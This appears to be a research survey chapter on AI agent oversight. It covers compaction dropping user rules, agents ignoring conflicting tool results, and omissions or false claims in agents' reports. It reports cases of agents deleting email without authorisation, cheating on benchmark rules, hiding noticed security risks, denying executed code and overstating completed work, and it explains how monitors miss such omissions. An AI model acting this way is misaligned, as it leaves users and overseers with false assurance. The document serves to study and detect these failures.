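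The summary request in Anthropic's kit asks for any constraints the user specified and any promises made to the user. Anthropic's *Compaction* documents a server-side version, labeled January 2026, whose shorter default request asks for "the state, next steps, learnings etc." and doesn't mention constraints. Developers can replace either request with their own.

A long session may need many compactions. Each new summary draws on the previous one and whatever has happened since, so a detail left out of one summary will be missing from later ones unless the agent comes across it again.

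### Agents that manage their own context

Salle and colleagues describe several systems that let the model decide what to drop and when. SelfCompact (2026) is a harness in which the model chooses when and how to compact. In Context-Folding (2025), the agent branches off to do a subtask, then condenses those steps into a short summary when it returns. AgentFold (2026) trains an agent to condense its history as it works, and MemAgent trains a model to keep a fixed-length memory while it reads a long input. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its Composer model with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful behavior, and included self-summarization in that training.

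If the reward in this kind of training depends only on finishing the task, the model is not penalized for dropping "do not email the supplier" unless the forbidden email also makes the task fail. The same model learns both to write the summaries and to read them, much like the selector and predictor that learned together and communicated through a blank pixel. It could in principle develop a shorthand that an auditor would misread, although this inference rests only on an analogy with the image classifiers.

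In a milder arrangement, a rule decides what to delete, and the model gets a warning first. Anthropic's software can prompt Claude to save important material to memory files when clearing is near. *Compaction*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, describes a similar optional warning, which is off by default. The memory files then hold a second set of retained material, chosen by the model instead of the rule.

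*Recursive language models* describes a way to avoid compacting a long input. The software stores the input outside the context window, and the model writes code to inspect parts of it. The full input stays in storage, but the model still selects what to read.

### What an outside auditor can read

OpenAI's guide to compaction describes automatic compaction, which runs when the conversation passes a length the developer has set. The response then includes an encrypted item that carries forward earlier state and reasoning, which the guide calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The guide says developers can drop everything before the latest such item to keep requests small. A developer who does this without saving a copy elsewhere has an item they cannot read and no history to compare it with.

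OpenAI also lets developers request compaction directly. According to OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, this returns all the user's messages followed by a single encrypted item. An auditor could therefore still read the user's instructions word for word, but a rule from a contract or a finding from a bank check would survive only if the encrypted item included it.

Anthropic's service returns a summary in ordinary language. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes the summary on the company's servers, and developers can supply their own instructions and keep recent turns word for word. *Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025) includes a worked example with two such summaries printed in full. An auditor can compare them with the saved history line by line. But the summary doesn't include the model's reasons for leaving something out, and Anthropic encrypts the reasoning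 that Claude's API returns.

| Operation | What the developer receives | What an auditor can learn with the saved history |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, automatic compaction | An encrypted item | What could have been kept, but not what was |
| OpenAI, compaction on request | All user messages and an encrypted item | That the user's messages survived; nothing directly about the rest |
| Anthropic, compaction | A readable summary | Which facts and rules are missing from the summary |
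| Anthropic, clearing of tool results | The number of results and tokens cleared | Which results the model lost, worked out from the settings |

The last row is possible because clearing follows a fixed order and happens on Anthropic's side, while the developer's application keeps the full history. In every row, the auditor can work only if someone saved that history, ideally with a record of each compaction.

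An auditor could still test an encrypted item indirectly by sending the compacted conversation back with a question such as "What must happen before we change a supplier's bank details?" If the model answered correctly and could not have guessed the answer, that would be good evidence that the rule survived. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because models sometimes fail to use information they have.

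Agent software adds its own layer between the model and the user. The Agent Client Protocol is a standard way for applications such as code editors to communicate with agents. The protocol's *session compaction* defines an optional field for an unencrypted summary that users can read, so an agent can follow the specification and report only that a compaction took place.

### A deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue reported that an agent called OpenClaw had started deleting her email without permission (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and had told it "don't action until I tell you to". By her account, this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. She couldn't stop it from her phone and ran to her computer.

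A screenshot with the post shows the agent running deletion commands while Yue repeatedly messages it to stop. The screenshot doesn't show the summary, so it can't confirm Yue's explanation that compaction removed the original instruction. Losing that instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent continued after the new ones.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged a similar case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. An agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Its history was compacted once it passed 100,000 tokens. The agent then received a scripted message to carry on, such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion. The researchers ran each of five versions of this message with 20 random seeds, for 100 sessions in total.

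The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of those 30. The agent therefore deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the instruction was missing and 8% of those where it remained.

Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained partly because the summaries could also distort the task. In one published example, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

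### The summary decides whether the rule holds

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how compaction affects rule-following, using seven models and nine tasks. In each task, the agent received a rule, did a long stretch of unrelated work, and then got a request that would break the rule. Software checked the agent's final action for the forbidden effect, such as an email to an address outside the company, so no human or model had to judge the result.

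Five of the rules were arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit of $100. The other four were safety norms that models often follow without a rule, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Chen ran every task three times per model under seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes in all. These are the pooled results for the main conditions, with 189 episodes in each:

| Condition | Episodes in which the agent broke the rule |
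|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule in the full history | 0% |
| Rule given, then history compacted | 30% |
| Rule added back after compaction | 0% |

Agents that had never received a rule (first row) did the forbidden thing only about half the time, so the 30% in the third row means that compaction undid nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse after compaction (59%) than with no rule at all (37%). Chen suggests this happened because the summary drops the rule while making the pending task look normal, but the difference is 16 of 27 episodes against 10 of 27, which could be chance.

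Violations rose most for company policies, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for the safety norms. The largest increases were for a rule to write emails only in English (67 points) and a ban on emailing outsiders (62). No model revealed the social security number or switched off audit logging after compaction. A safety test that used only obvious harms would have missed most of the problem, because models have learned to avoid many of those harms in training, while a company's own rules exist only in the context.

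Chen also found that outsiders who control only some of the material an agent reads can deliberately cause such losses. Another model judged whether each summary from five of the agents still contained the rule, including summaries from runs with these attempts. The agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, but broke it in 38% of the 315 episodes where the summary left it out. A keyword check on all seven models gave similar violation rates of 1% and 43%.

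That comparison alone doesn't prove the missing rule was the cause, since the summaries that kept rules could have come from easier tasks or more careful models. In a counterfactual replay that controlled for this, a GLM-5.1 agent broke the rule 60% of the time with a summary that omitted it and 0% of the time when the rule was restored to the same summary. The agent also never broke the rule with the full history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone wasn't responsible, at least at that modest length.

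Chen had three models write summaries for one another on the company policies, to separate the effect of the summary from that of the agent. Each figure is the share of 15 episodes in which the agent broke the rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

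GLM had no violations after compaction in the main test, but it broke the rule 53% of the time when it worked from another model's summary. Its safety in the main test came from the summaries it wrote. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent. This is slightly overstated, because with DeepSeek's summaries the rate varied from 33% to 93% depending on the agent. Still, an operator who tests an agent and later switches to a cheaper model for summaries has changed the component that affects violations more.

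Cutting Chen's summary limit from 300 words to 15 also reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23% and raised violations from 7% to 28%. The main test deliberately used a tight limit. An example summary in Anthropic's documentation is 3,500 tokens long, which leaves far more room for a one-line rule, so the 30% figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for ordinary products.

With three models and the five company policies, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, because harnesses generally don't compact that message. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool result.

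### How many instructions survive

After the inbox case, Wang and colleagues built ConPACT, a set of tests for what they call *side constraints*. These are a user's instructions about how to carry out a task, and they apply until the user changes them. An example is "show me the draft before sending anything from now on". Removing this instruction would leave the task the same but make more ways of doing it acceptable.

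They wrote 15 side constraints and inserted each into 50 histories in each of three settings: chat, tool use and long research tasks. Each history was about 100,000 tokens long. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the new context still contained the constraint. On average, the constraint survived 17% of the time, the same figure that Shah and Kathrotia cite.

Results varied widely around the average. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved almost no constraints, as expected, because the constraints were at the start. When GPT-5.4-mini summarized histories of 220,000 tokens, it kept between 6.7% and 98% of constraints, depending on the setting. Some models kept about 90% of constraints from tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, but the share declined as the histories grew. The summaries stayed about the same length, so each one had to cover more material.

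The chat histories were also artificial. The researchers joined an average of 128 separate conversations to reach 100,000 tokens, so a summarizer could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as out of date by the last. But retention was also low in the research histories, which were single continuous tasks. When gpt-oss-120b summarized research histories it had produced itself, it kept only 8.4% of the constraints. In a further test with 126 constraints already present in real software requests, no method kept more than 28.6%.

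A model may comply with a constraint it no longer has, simply because that is how it would behave anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate *effective retention*:

ER = (c_comp − c_none) / (c_best − c_none)

Here c_comp is the compliance rate after compaction, c_none is the rate with no constraint, and c_best is the rate when the constraint appears right after the summary. A score of 1 means compaction did not reduce compliance, and 0 means agents complied no more often than they would with no constraint. In Chen's pooled results, agents complied in 70% of episodes after compaction, 53% with no constraint, and 100% when the constraint was added back, which gives a score of (70 − 53) / (100 − 53) = 0.36.

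### Keeping rules out of the summary

Improving the summary request helps only partly. When Wang and colleagues asked the summarizer specifically for side constraints, the summaries kept more of them, but still fewer than 40% in the chat setting.

Their alternative is a separate extractor that keeps a list of the user's constraints apart from the task summary. The software attaches this list after each compaction, and neither the summarizer nor the agent has to change. More than 90% of constraints survived in all three settings, and models complied with them 93.4% to 96.3% of the time.

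Chen's version, *constraint pinning*, keeps the rules away from the summarizer and reinserts them after every compaction. It added about 47 tokens and brought violations to 0% for all seven models. In a larger repetition with five models, violations were also 0%, with a margin of error of up to 1.4%. Chen reports that simple pinning still fails in some harder tests.

Both methods depend on recognizing a rule. That is easy for "never email outsiders" in a policy file but harder for a contract clause on page nine that the agent reads in passing, and the extractor is for instructions that users give. Besides providing protection, the list is useful to an overseer because it is short and separate, so a person can check it against the instructions they remember giving.

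### Why benchmark scores hardly change

Salle and colleagues tested four commercial models on long tasks such as reproducing machine learning papers, rebuilding programs from scratch, and training small language models. They used the same harness for every run but varied the threshold at which it compacted the history, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the low threshold, the two GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. At the high threshold, Claude and the GPT models had two or fewer.

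For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, this made no measurable difference to their scores. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored about 0.60 on the papers at 260,000 tokens and above but 0.38 at 160,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely filled enough of its context to need compaction, so its results are weak evidence about compaction's effects. The study covers only a few tasks with two runs each, so it could have missed small effects.

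None of the other methods beat an ordinary summary by the agent, and some did worse with particular models. GPT-5.4's score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when the harness removed old reasoning before summarizing, and by the same amount when a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries. Neither change affected Claude Opus 4.6. Saving the full history to a file that the agent could reopen did not improve results, but it would let an auditor see what the summary left out.

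The summaries lost rules while the scores stayed level. The program-building task had three rules against cheating, stated once in the first message: do not copy the original program, use the internet, or derive the code from the original. The summary instructions included a request for constraints that should persist, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules. That average rose to 1.93 by the tenth compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

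Salle and colleagues attribute the increase to each summary building on the last. The increase may also reflect which models remained in the average. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries were missing 2.73 rules on average, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the GPT models account for most of the late compactions, the average would rise even without further loss.

The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules didn't cause it. Salle and colleagues point out that cheating may instead cause the loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it in a summary. An auditor who finds a rule missing therefore can't assume that the loss was accidental.

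They also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, which contained 269 instructions from before a compaction. Here the next summary kept 81%, far more than the 17% in ConPACT. The two figures count different things. More than a third of the 269 were descriptions of what to build, which ConPACT wouldn't count as side constraints, and the real sessions involved no planted instructions. The losses were uneven:

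| Type of instruction | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Their explanation is that an agent can work out what it is building from its own files. But those files don't record the user's instruction to leave the payment module alone. Benchmarks have a fixed goal, no user who adds instructions partway through, and files that survive every compaction, so most of what a summary loses is easy to recover. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that compaction is safe. Newer models may write better summaries, as the difference between GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 suggests, and all the models in the study are now older than the best available.

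### Lost facts

These studies measure lost instructions, and much less is known about lost facts. Salle and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which an agent built on GPT-5 compacted its input as it worked. The agent scored 70.5 on a set of web research questions, where a few documents hold the answer, and 0.1 on a task where the answer depends on almost every line. They also cite a 2026 study by Zahn and Chana, who found that repeated compaction progressively loses facts as well as rules. Anthropic's documentation advises against using its kit's compaction for tasks that require precise recall of early details.

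In Navid's worked example, an agent on Claude Sonnet 5.5 handles five customer support tickets, with compaction set to start unusually early. The first summary records that a customer named John Williams reported an invalid tracking number, and includes the number. The second records only that the tracking number was "reported invalid", and leaves out the refund policy that the first one described.

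Neither loss hurt the task, because the ticket was already complete. If the customer wrote again, the agent could probably look the number up, as long as the summary still showed that it existed. A fact is harder to recover if it was recorded only in the history, as with a reply from a bank service that would return a different result today.

None of these studies measures what an overseer would most want to know, which is how often summaries drop findings that count against what the agent is about to do. In the supplier check, for example, a summary could keep "account check completed" but drop the name on the account, and the agent would have no reason to run the check again.

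## How agents choose among tool outputs

In the supplier check, the agent received both services' answers about the new bank account, but its report left out the mismatched name. Neither search nor compaction explains the omission.

An overseer who investigates such a case has to separate *exposure*, meaning that an item reached the agent's context, from *use*, meaning that the item affected what the agent did. A complete log of tool results is enough to determine exposure. Use is harder to establish, since an agent can receive a result and ignore it, or reach the same answer without it.

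### From a tool's return to the next step

When a tool returns a long result, the harness can paste it into the prompt, perhaps with the middle cut out. Many harnesses now save it to a file instead and give the model a short preview or a table of contents. The model then chooses which parts to read and when to stop. This saves tokens and keeps the full result in storage, but the model may never open the part that matters.

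In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. They used 158 multiple-choice questions, such as what pH a solution has after someone adds acid. The wrong options usually differ from the right one only in the last digit, so the agent has to run a simulation. PHREEQC's reports can reach about 847,000 characters. In the *inline* condition, the harness pasted the report into the prompt and cut the middle out of any report longer than 100,000 characters. In the other condition, the agent received a table of contents with line numbers and had to open the lines it wanted.

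PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input. The researchers could therefore rerun all 11,007 simulations the agents had run and check three things about each attempt without a human or model judge:

- *Build*: whether any of the agent's simulations printed the right value.
- *Exposure*: if so, whether that value reached the agent in a tool result.
- *Closure*: if it did, whether the agent gave the right answer.

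| Model | Delivery | Build | Exposure | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Inline | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Table of contents | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Inline | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Inline | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Table of contents | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the right value about as often whether they received the report inline or a table of contents, but with the table of contents they saw that value and answered with it less often. Their overall accuracy fell by 11.3 and 7.9 percentage points, respectively. To confirm the cause, the researchers resumed GPT-5.2 from the same finished simulation on 131 questions, once with the report inline and once with the table of contents. Accuracy was 71.2% with the inline report and 61.8% with the table of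 contents.

### Evidence substitution

Most of the loss came from a second file. An agent can ask PHREEQC to write chosen values to this file, which shows more digits than the report. With the table of contents, the three GPT models never opened the report in 42% to 60% of attempts, and usually read their own file instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in only about 10% of attempts. Zhang and colleagues use the term *evidence substitution* for when an agent leaves the tool's main output unopened and answers from output it defined itself.

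In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751, which was the right option. GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 in its own file, truncated it and chose 2.750. When rounding a number gave the right option but truncating it gave a wrong one, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong one in 26 of 35 cases. At other times, the agent's file contained a different quantity.

Telling agents to round correctly didn't help, but telling them to treat the report as authoritative and take the value from it raised closure to about 99%. GPT-5.2 returned to its inline accuracy, while GPT-5.1 stayed about five points below. An operator can give this instruction only when they know which source is right, which may not be the case with two bank-checking services.

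The problem was not visible in GPT-5.4's final accuracy, which was about the same with either delivery. With the table of contents, the model computed the right value more often but lost that gain by reading the wrong file. When told to use the report, it scored about eight points higher than in either original condition. These are older models, and the GPT models ran at default settings, so the size of the effect may differ in current agents.

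### When the preview hides a competing record

A preview can also hide a choice from an agent. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents on requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched. The study varied what the search returned and recorded how often the agent went ahead without asking which reservation the user meant. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

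| What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| One match, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One match and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models opened the second reservation whenever the search included it in its count of matches, and then did not act. Without any sign of a second match, they acted almost as often as when only one reservation existed. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can look up is the same whether one record matches or two, it must act equally often in both cases before it asks a question. A better model would not help in that situation, because the fault is in the harness or search tool.

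### Silent conflict resolution

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested conflicts between a user's stored memories and *skills*, which are instruction files that developers write for particular jobs. In one scenario, a memory records that the user deploys software to an old server, the skill requires a new one, and the user asks only to start the deployment. Nothing tells the agent which source takes priority.

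Three open models completed 1,383 runs across 52 such scenarios. In 887 of these runs, the model resolved the conflict by calling a tool, and 98.8% of those runs contained no text besides the call. Across all runs, the model proceeded while mentioning the conflict or justifying its choice in 5.1%, stopped to ask the user in 5.9%, and disclosed nothing in the other 89%. Software identified disclosures by their wording, so it may have missed some.

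In conflicts over facts or procedures, all three models also followed the skill more often when it was placed closer to the user's request. Someone who reads only the resulting tool call sees a server address but can't tell that the order of the sources helped determine it.

Pandey then added a rule that skills take absolute precedence. Compliance mostly rose, but GPT-OSS-20B stopped to ask in only 11 of 156 runs, down from 31 of 155. In conflicts over permissions, it had usually refused irreversible actions that the user's memory prohibited. With the rule, it followed the skill in 90% of these runs, up from 28%. Disclosure fell only in this model. The two Llama models, which had rarely disclosed a conflict, did so slightly more often (29 runs, up from 18). A priority rule gives an agent less reason to ask, but the user still needs to know when the agent has overridden a stored preference.

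Pandey argues that disclosure was "structurally unavailable" because the tool call was the model's entire output and had no place for an explanation. This probably accounts for much of the silence, but text was possible, since 11 of the 887 runs included some. Of the 506 runs that contained text, 70% didn't mention the conflict. A deployed agent also usually writes to the user after its tools have run, so it has another chance to explain.

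### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that agents rarely take that chance. They gave 14 models three tools and altered the tools' outputs. The table shows how often the false content appeared in the final answer, first for all items and then for those the model answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Alteration | All items | Items the model knew |
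|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A plausible wrong answer in the results | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second model that summarizes documents | A false claim in place of a main claim | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | Numbers scaled up or down by a factor of up to two, half with the sign reversed | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Relying on a tool is reasonable when the model can't answer the question on its own, so the last column is better evidence of a problem. For example, all 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after reading altered search results.

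In the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user. Excluding one model, Muse Glimmer, the figure was 1.5%. Yet many agents had expressed doubt in their reasoning. When two Qwen reasoning models repeated a false result from the code executor, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and included the correct value in 73% and 64%. In the search tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 63% of its available reasoning summaries, but none of the corresponding answers contained a warning.

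A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch many of these cases, but how much it can read depends on the developer. Qwen's full reasoning was available, while OpenAI and Google supplied only summaries. Only 4% to 15% of the summaries from two small GPT models included any mention of a conflict, though a summary can omit doubts that were in the full reasoning.

The agents also seem to have trusted numbers more when they came from a tool. Six models adopted altered code results 40.2% of the time after running the code themselves, but 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. The two conditions differed in other ways, including whether the agent had tools. Telling agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the tool, and barely affected accuracy when the results were correct.

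### A standard for disclosure

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies what an agent should do when its evidence conflicts. The test set has 263 pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair differ in a single detail. The agent should complete one task, and in the other it should decline, ask a question or point out a problem. In one pair, a user wants a briefing based on a policy document that should be the approved 2024 version, but in the second task the official registry lists the document as 2025.

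To pass the conflicting-evidence category, the agent must clearly tell the user that the sources disagree. That is enough if the task is only to report information, but if the task involves an action, the agent must also hold off on the disputed action. An agent fails if it acts first and adds a warning later, or if it stops without explaining why. By this standard, the supplier agent should have reported the name on the account and left the payment recommendation open.

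Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories. On average, 17 models handled both versions correctly in 28% of pairs, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, did so in 40%. Most errors were on the version with the conflict. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that newer models handle at least some kinds of conflict much better.

Liu and colleagues also checked what agents had seen before they failed, in the three categories where the problem appears only in tool results. In 74% of these failures, the agent had already received the result that revealed the problem but failed to use it. In 23% it never came across that result, and in the remaining 3% it acted too early to have seen it.

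An agent can miss a conflict in a result it receives. In one task, a location log put a person in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes, and none of the models the researchers examined flagged the conflict. Gemini 3 Flash ran a verification tool that checked only the times, then reported that everything matched.

Agents can also err by flagging every apparent conflict. One record was marked "disputed", but two other fields showed that the dispute was over, and two models stopped when they should have continued. When the researchers added strict instructions to refuse or ask if anything was unclear, Gemini 3 Flash's score across all categories rose from 40% to 63%. Claude Opus 4.7, which was already more cautious, fell from 59% to 51% because it declined more of the tasks it should have completed.

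### What an auditor could require

Zhao and colleagues offer a test for when an agent may act on an assumption, such as "this account belongs to the supplier". The agent must have seen evidence that settles the question, have the user's answer, or disclose its doubt while the user can still undo the action. Disclosure alone would not be enough for an irreversible payment.

An auditor could have the harness enforce part of this. Before a payment goes through, the tool call would need a field naming any source the agent overrode, the source it followed, what each returned, and the reason for the choice. The harness could then check that both results appear in the log with the stated values. It should also record which parts of stored files the agent opened, because an auditor can't tell from the final answer that the agent skipped the main report.

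An empty field would not prove there was no conflict. The agent may have missed one, as with the location log, or the search tool may never have returned the second record. Pandey suggests having separate software look for contradictions before the model receives the material. Such software would catch two different names on a bank account more easily than an impossible journey.

Another possible check uses the model's internal activations. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of three open models, and these classifiers distinguished correct from altered code results almost perfectly. Such a classifier could alert an overseer when the agent reports nothing, but only the model's operator can run it, and it may miss errors unlike the artificial ones it was trained on.

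A completed field would show that the agent identified a conflict, but the model might have chosen for another reason, such as the order of the results, and produced the stated reason afterward. The agent might also fill in the field but omit the conflict from its final report. Counterfactual replays could test the influence of the overridden result by removing it, and the effect of order by swapping the two results.

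## What agents leave out of their reports and stated reasoning

An agent selects evidence for the last time when it writes its final report. It chooses from everything that happened during the run, including errors, abandoned attempts, doubts and conflicting results. The report is usually a few paragraphs long, and many overseers read only that. The clerk in the supplier check, for example, has five lines on which to base a $48,000 payment.

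### True statements that hide a problem

Suppose the supplier agent writes "An account check found no problem." One of the two services it called did find no problem, but the other gave a different name for the account. A monitor that checks each sentence against the agent's record would find the matching result and accept the sentence. It would have no reason to look at the other result, because nothing in the report refers to it.

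A monitor that reads only the report can't catch this omission. The agent could have written the same five lines after a run in which both services agreed, so the monitor has to reach the same verdict on both runs. It can miss misconduct for the same reason. An agent that opens confidential files without permission and then completes its task properly can write a report that is entirely true but doesn't mention the files.

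A report that listed every action would be as long as the log, and few people would read it, so a short report is not suspicious in itself. Overseers need to know which events the agent left out, not just how many.

### How much of a session reaches the report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* found that reports refer to 9.4% of an agent's actions. It used SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents. A language model split each of 5,115 final reports into separate claims. Fixed rules then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, and the model did the matching where the rules failed. Any action without a matching claim counted as omitted.

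The figure is low largely because the sessions were long and the reports short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so even if all four matched, they would cover only about 7% of 59 actions. The measure shows how little of the process a reader sees, but it counts opening a file the same as deleting a folder, so it doesn't show whether the omitted actions mattered.

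After adjustment for the number of actions and claims, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. According to the paper's abstract, omission did not depend on later correction. Either way, a difference this small would be useless as a warning sign.

In 2,327 sessions, the agent had also stated a plan. The further it departed from that plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than its actions (a correlation of 0.55, where 1 is the maximum). A developer reading the report could therefore believe the agent had followed its plan when it had not. The comparison uses only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, and most reports contain too few claims for a more detailed one.

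### Questions that the report cannot answer

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured omissions by asking questions about the agents' work. Agents completed 37 programming tasks in four stages, in which they investigated a bug, fixed it, tested the fix and assessed the remaining risk. At each stage, a language model extracted facts from the full record, such as failures, decisions and risks, and turned a sample of them into questions. The same model then tried to answer them from different amounts of material and, in a separate step, did much of the grading. The main analysis included 4,799 questions.

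| What the reader had | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| A structured summary, about 3,000 characters | 45.2% |
| All the agent's reports so far, about 6,600 characters | 52.0% |
| Everything the terminal displayed, about 25,500 characters | 73.6% |
| The full execution record, including reasoning | 92.7% |

The gap between the reports and the full record is 40.7 percentage points. When the researchers asked the agents the questions directly, the agents answered 93.6% correctly, so the information was available to anyone who knew what to ask.

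In one task, an agent working on Django, a framework for building websites, found a risk in its own fix. With certain customized user accounts, changing a password and then visiting from another device could crash the page instead of logging the user out. The agent's progress reports did not convey this risk, and a supervisor who didn't know about it would be unlikely to ask.

The gap was still 34.8 points at the end of 30 tasks in which hidden tests confirmed that the fix worked, even though the agents had just been told to assess remaining risks. It was 36.1 points for questions that two models both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions. The questions came from the full record, which gave that record a built-in advantage. Removing questions that the full record's reader could not answer at all widened the gap by only about half a point. The tasks were not a random sample, and difficult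 ones were underrepresented.

The reports often mentioned the subject of a lost fact without enough detail to answer the question about it. Two people examined 195 lost facts. One estimated that this happened in 55% of cases and that the report didn't mention the subject at all in 42%; the other estimated 59% and 34%. For 99 of the vaguely mentioned facts, another bare mention had no detectable effect on accuracy, whereas adding evidence from the record raised it by 19 points. The researchers chose that evidence knowing the answers, so some improvement was inevitable. Even so, a monitor that only checks whether a report mentions an event will overestimate how much a reader can learn from the report.

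Reports can be improved without making them longer. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports for 129 checkpoints at about the same length, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. Adding instructions to target the kinds of facts that reports usually miss did not detectably increase accuracy further.

Xu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate a supervisor. It changed its next instructions 18.9 percentage points more often when they gave it a fact that the reports had failed to convey than when they repeated something it could already have known. The evidence that it acted on the specific new fact was weaker.

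### Warnings that agents notice but do not report

An agent may express concern about a security problem while it works and then leave it out of the report. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, using the way Python programs load ready-made components, called modules, by name. If the working folder contains a file with the same name as a standard module, Python may load that file instead, which lets untrusted code run during ordinary work.

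The researchers gave agents a simple data task in a folder containing such a file. The file created a harmless marker and then loaded the genuine module, so the task could continue normally. They ran 15 models three times in each of two versions, for 90 trials. A file monitor outside the agents' environment recorded every change, so the researchers could confirm when the planted code had run.

The code ran in 62 trials. In 46 of these (74%), the agent's own text showed awareness of the risk at some point, but only 13 of the 62 agents (21%) mentioned it in their final reports. At least 33 agents therefore noticed the risk and left it out. Three of the 13 that mentioned it denied that the code had run, although the file monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions in those trials.

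Awareness here ranges from explaining exactly how the file could take over the import, as 28 of the 62 agents did, to noting only that the file writes a marker. Some agents may have considered the marker harmless, or not realized that the code had run. Models also expose different amounts of reasoning, and three trials per version are too few to compare one model with another.

In ten of the 62 trials, the agent had deleted or overwritten the marker by the end, so inspecting the folder afterwards would not have been a reliable check either.

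### False assurance in work reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked work reports for claims that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. Of 435 reports from randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one such claim, and 57 contained three or more. One researcher labeled the reports and another verified the labels. The sessions come from the same collection as those behind the 9.4% figure, so the two studies are not independent evidence about how agents behave elsewhere.

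The researchers also examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The tests and the upload were real, but the agent had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so it never reached the user's pull request (a proposed change awaiting review).

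In another case, an agent's earlier choice of which output to keep led to a false report. The agent ran a code checker and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed that the tool had examined 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages. An auditor with only the filtered output could easily have made the same mistake.

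Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. These cases include only errors that a user noticed, so the mix of error types may be different among errors that nobody caught.

The researchers then built a detector, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It breaks a report into claims and looks for support for each one in the record, guided by the types of error the researchers had found. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

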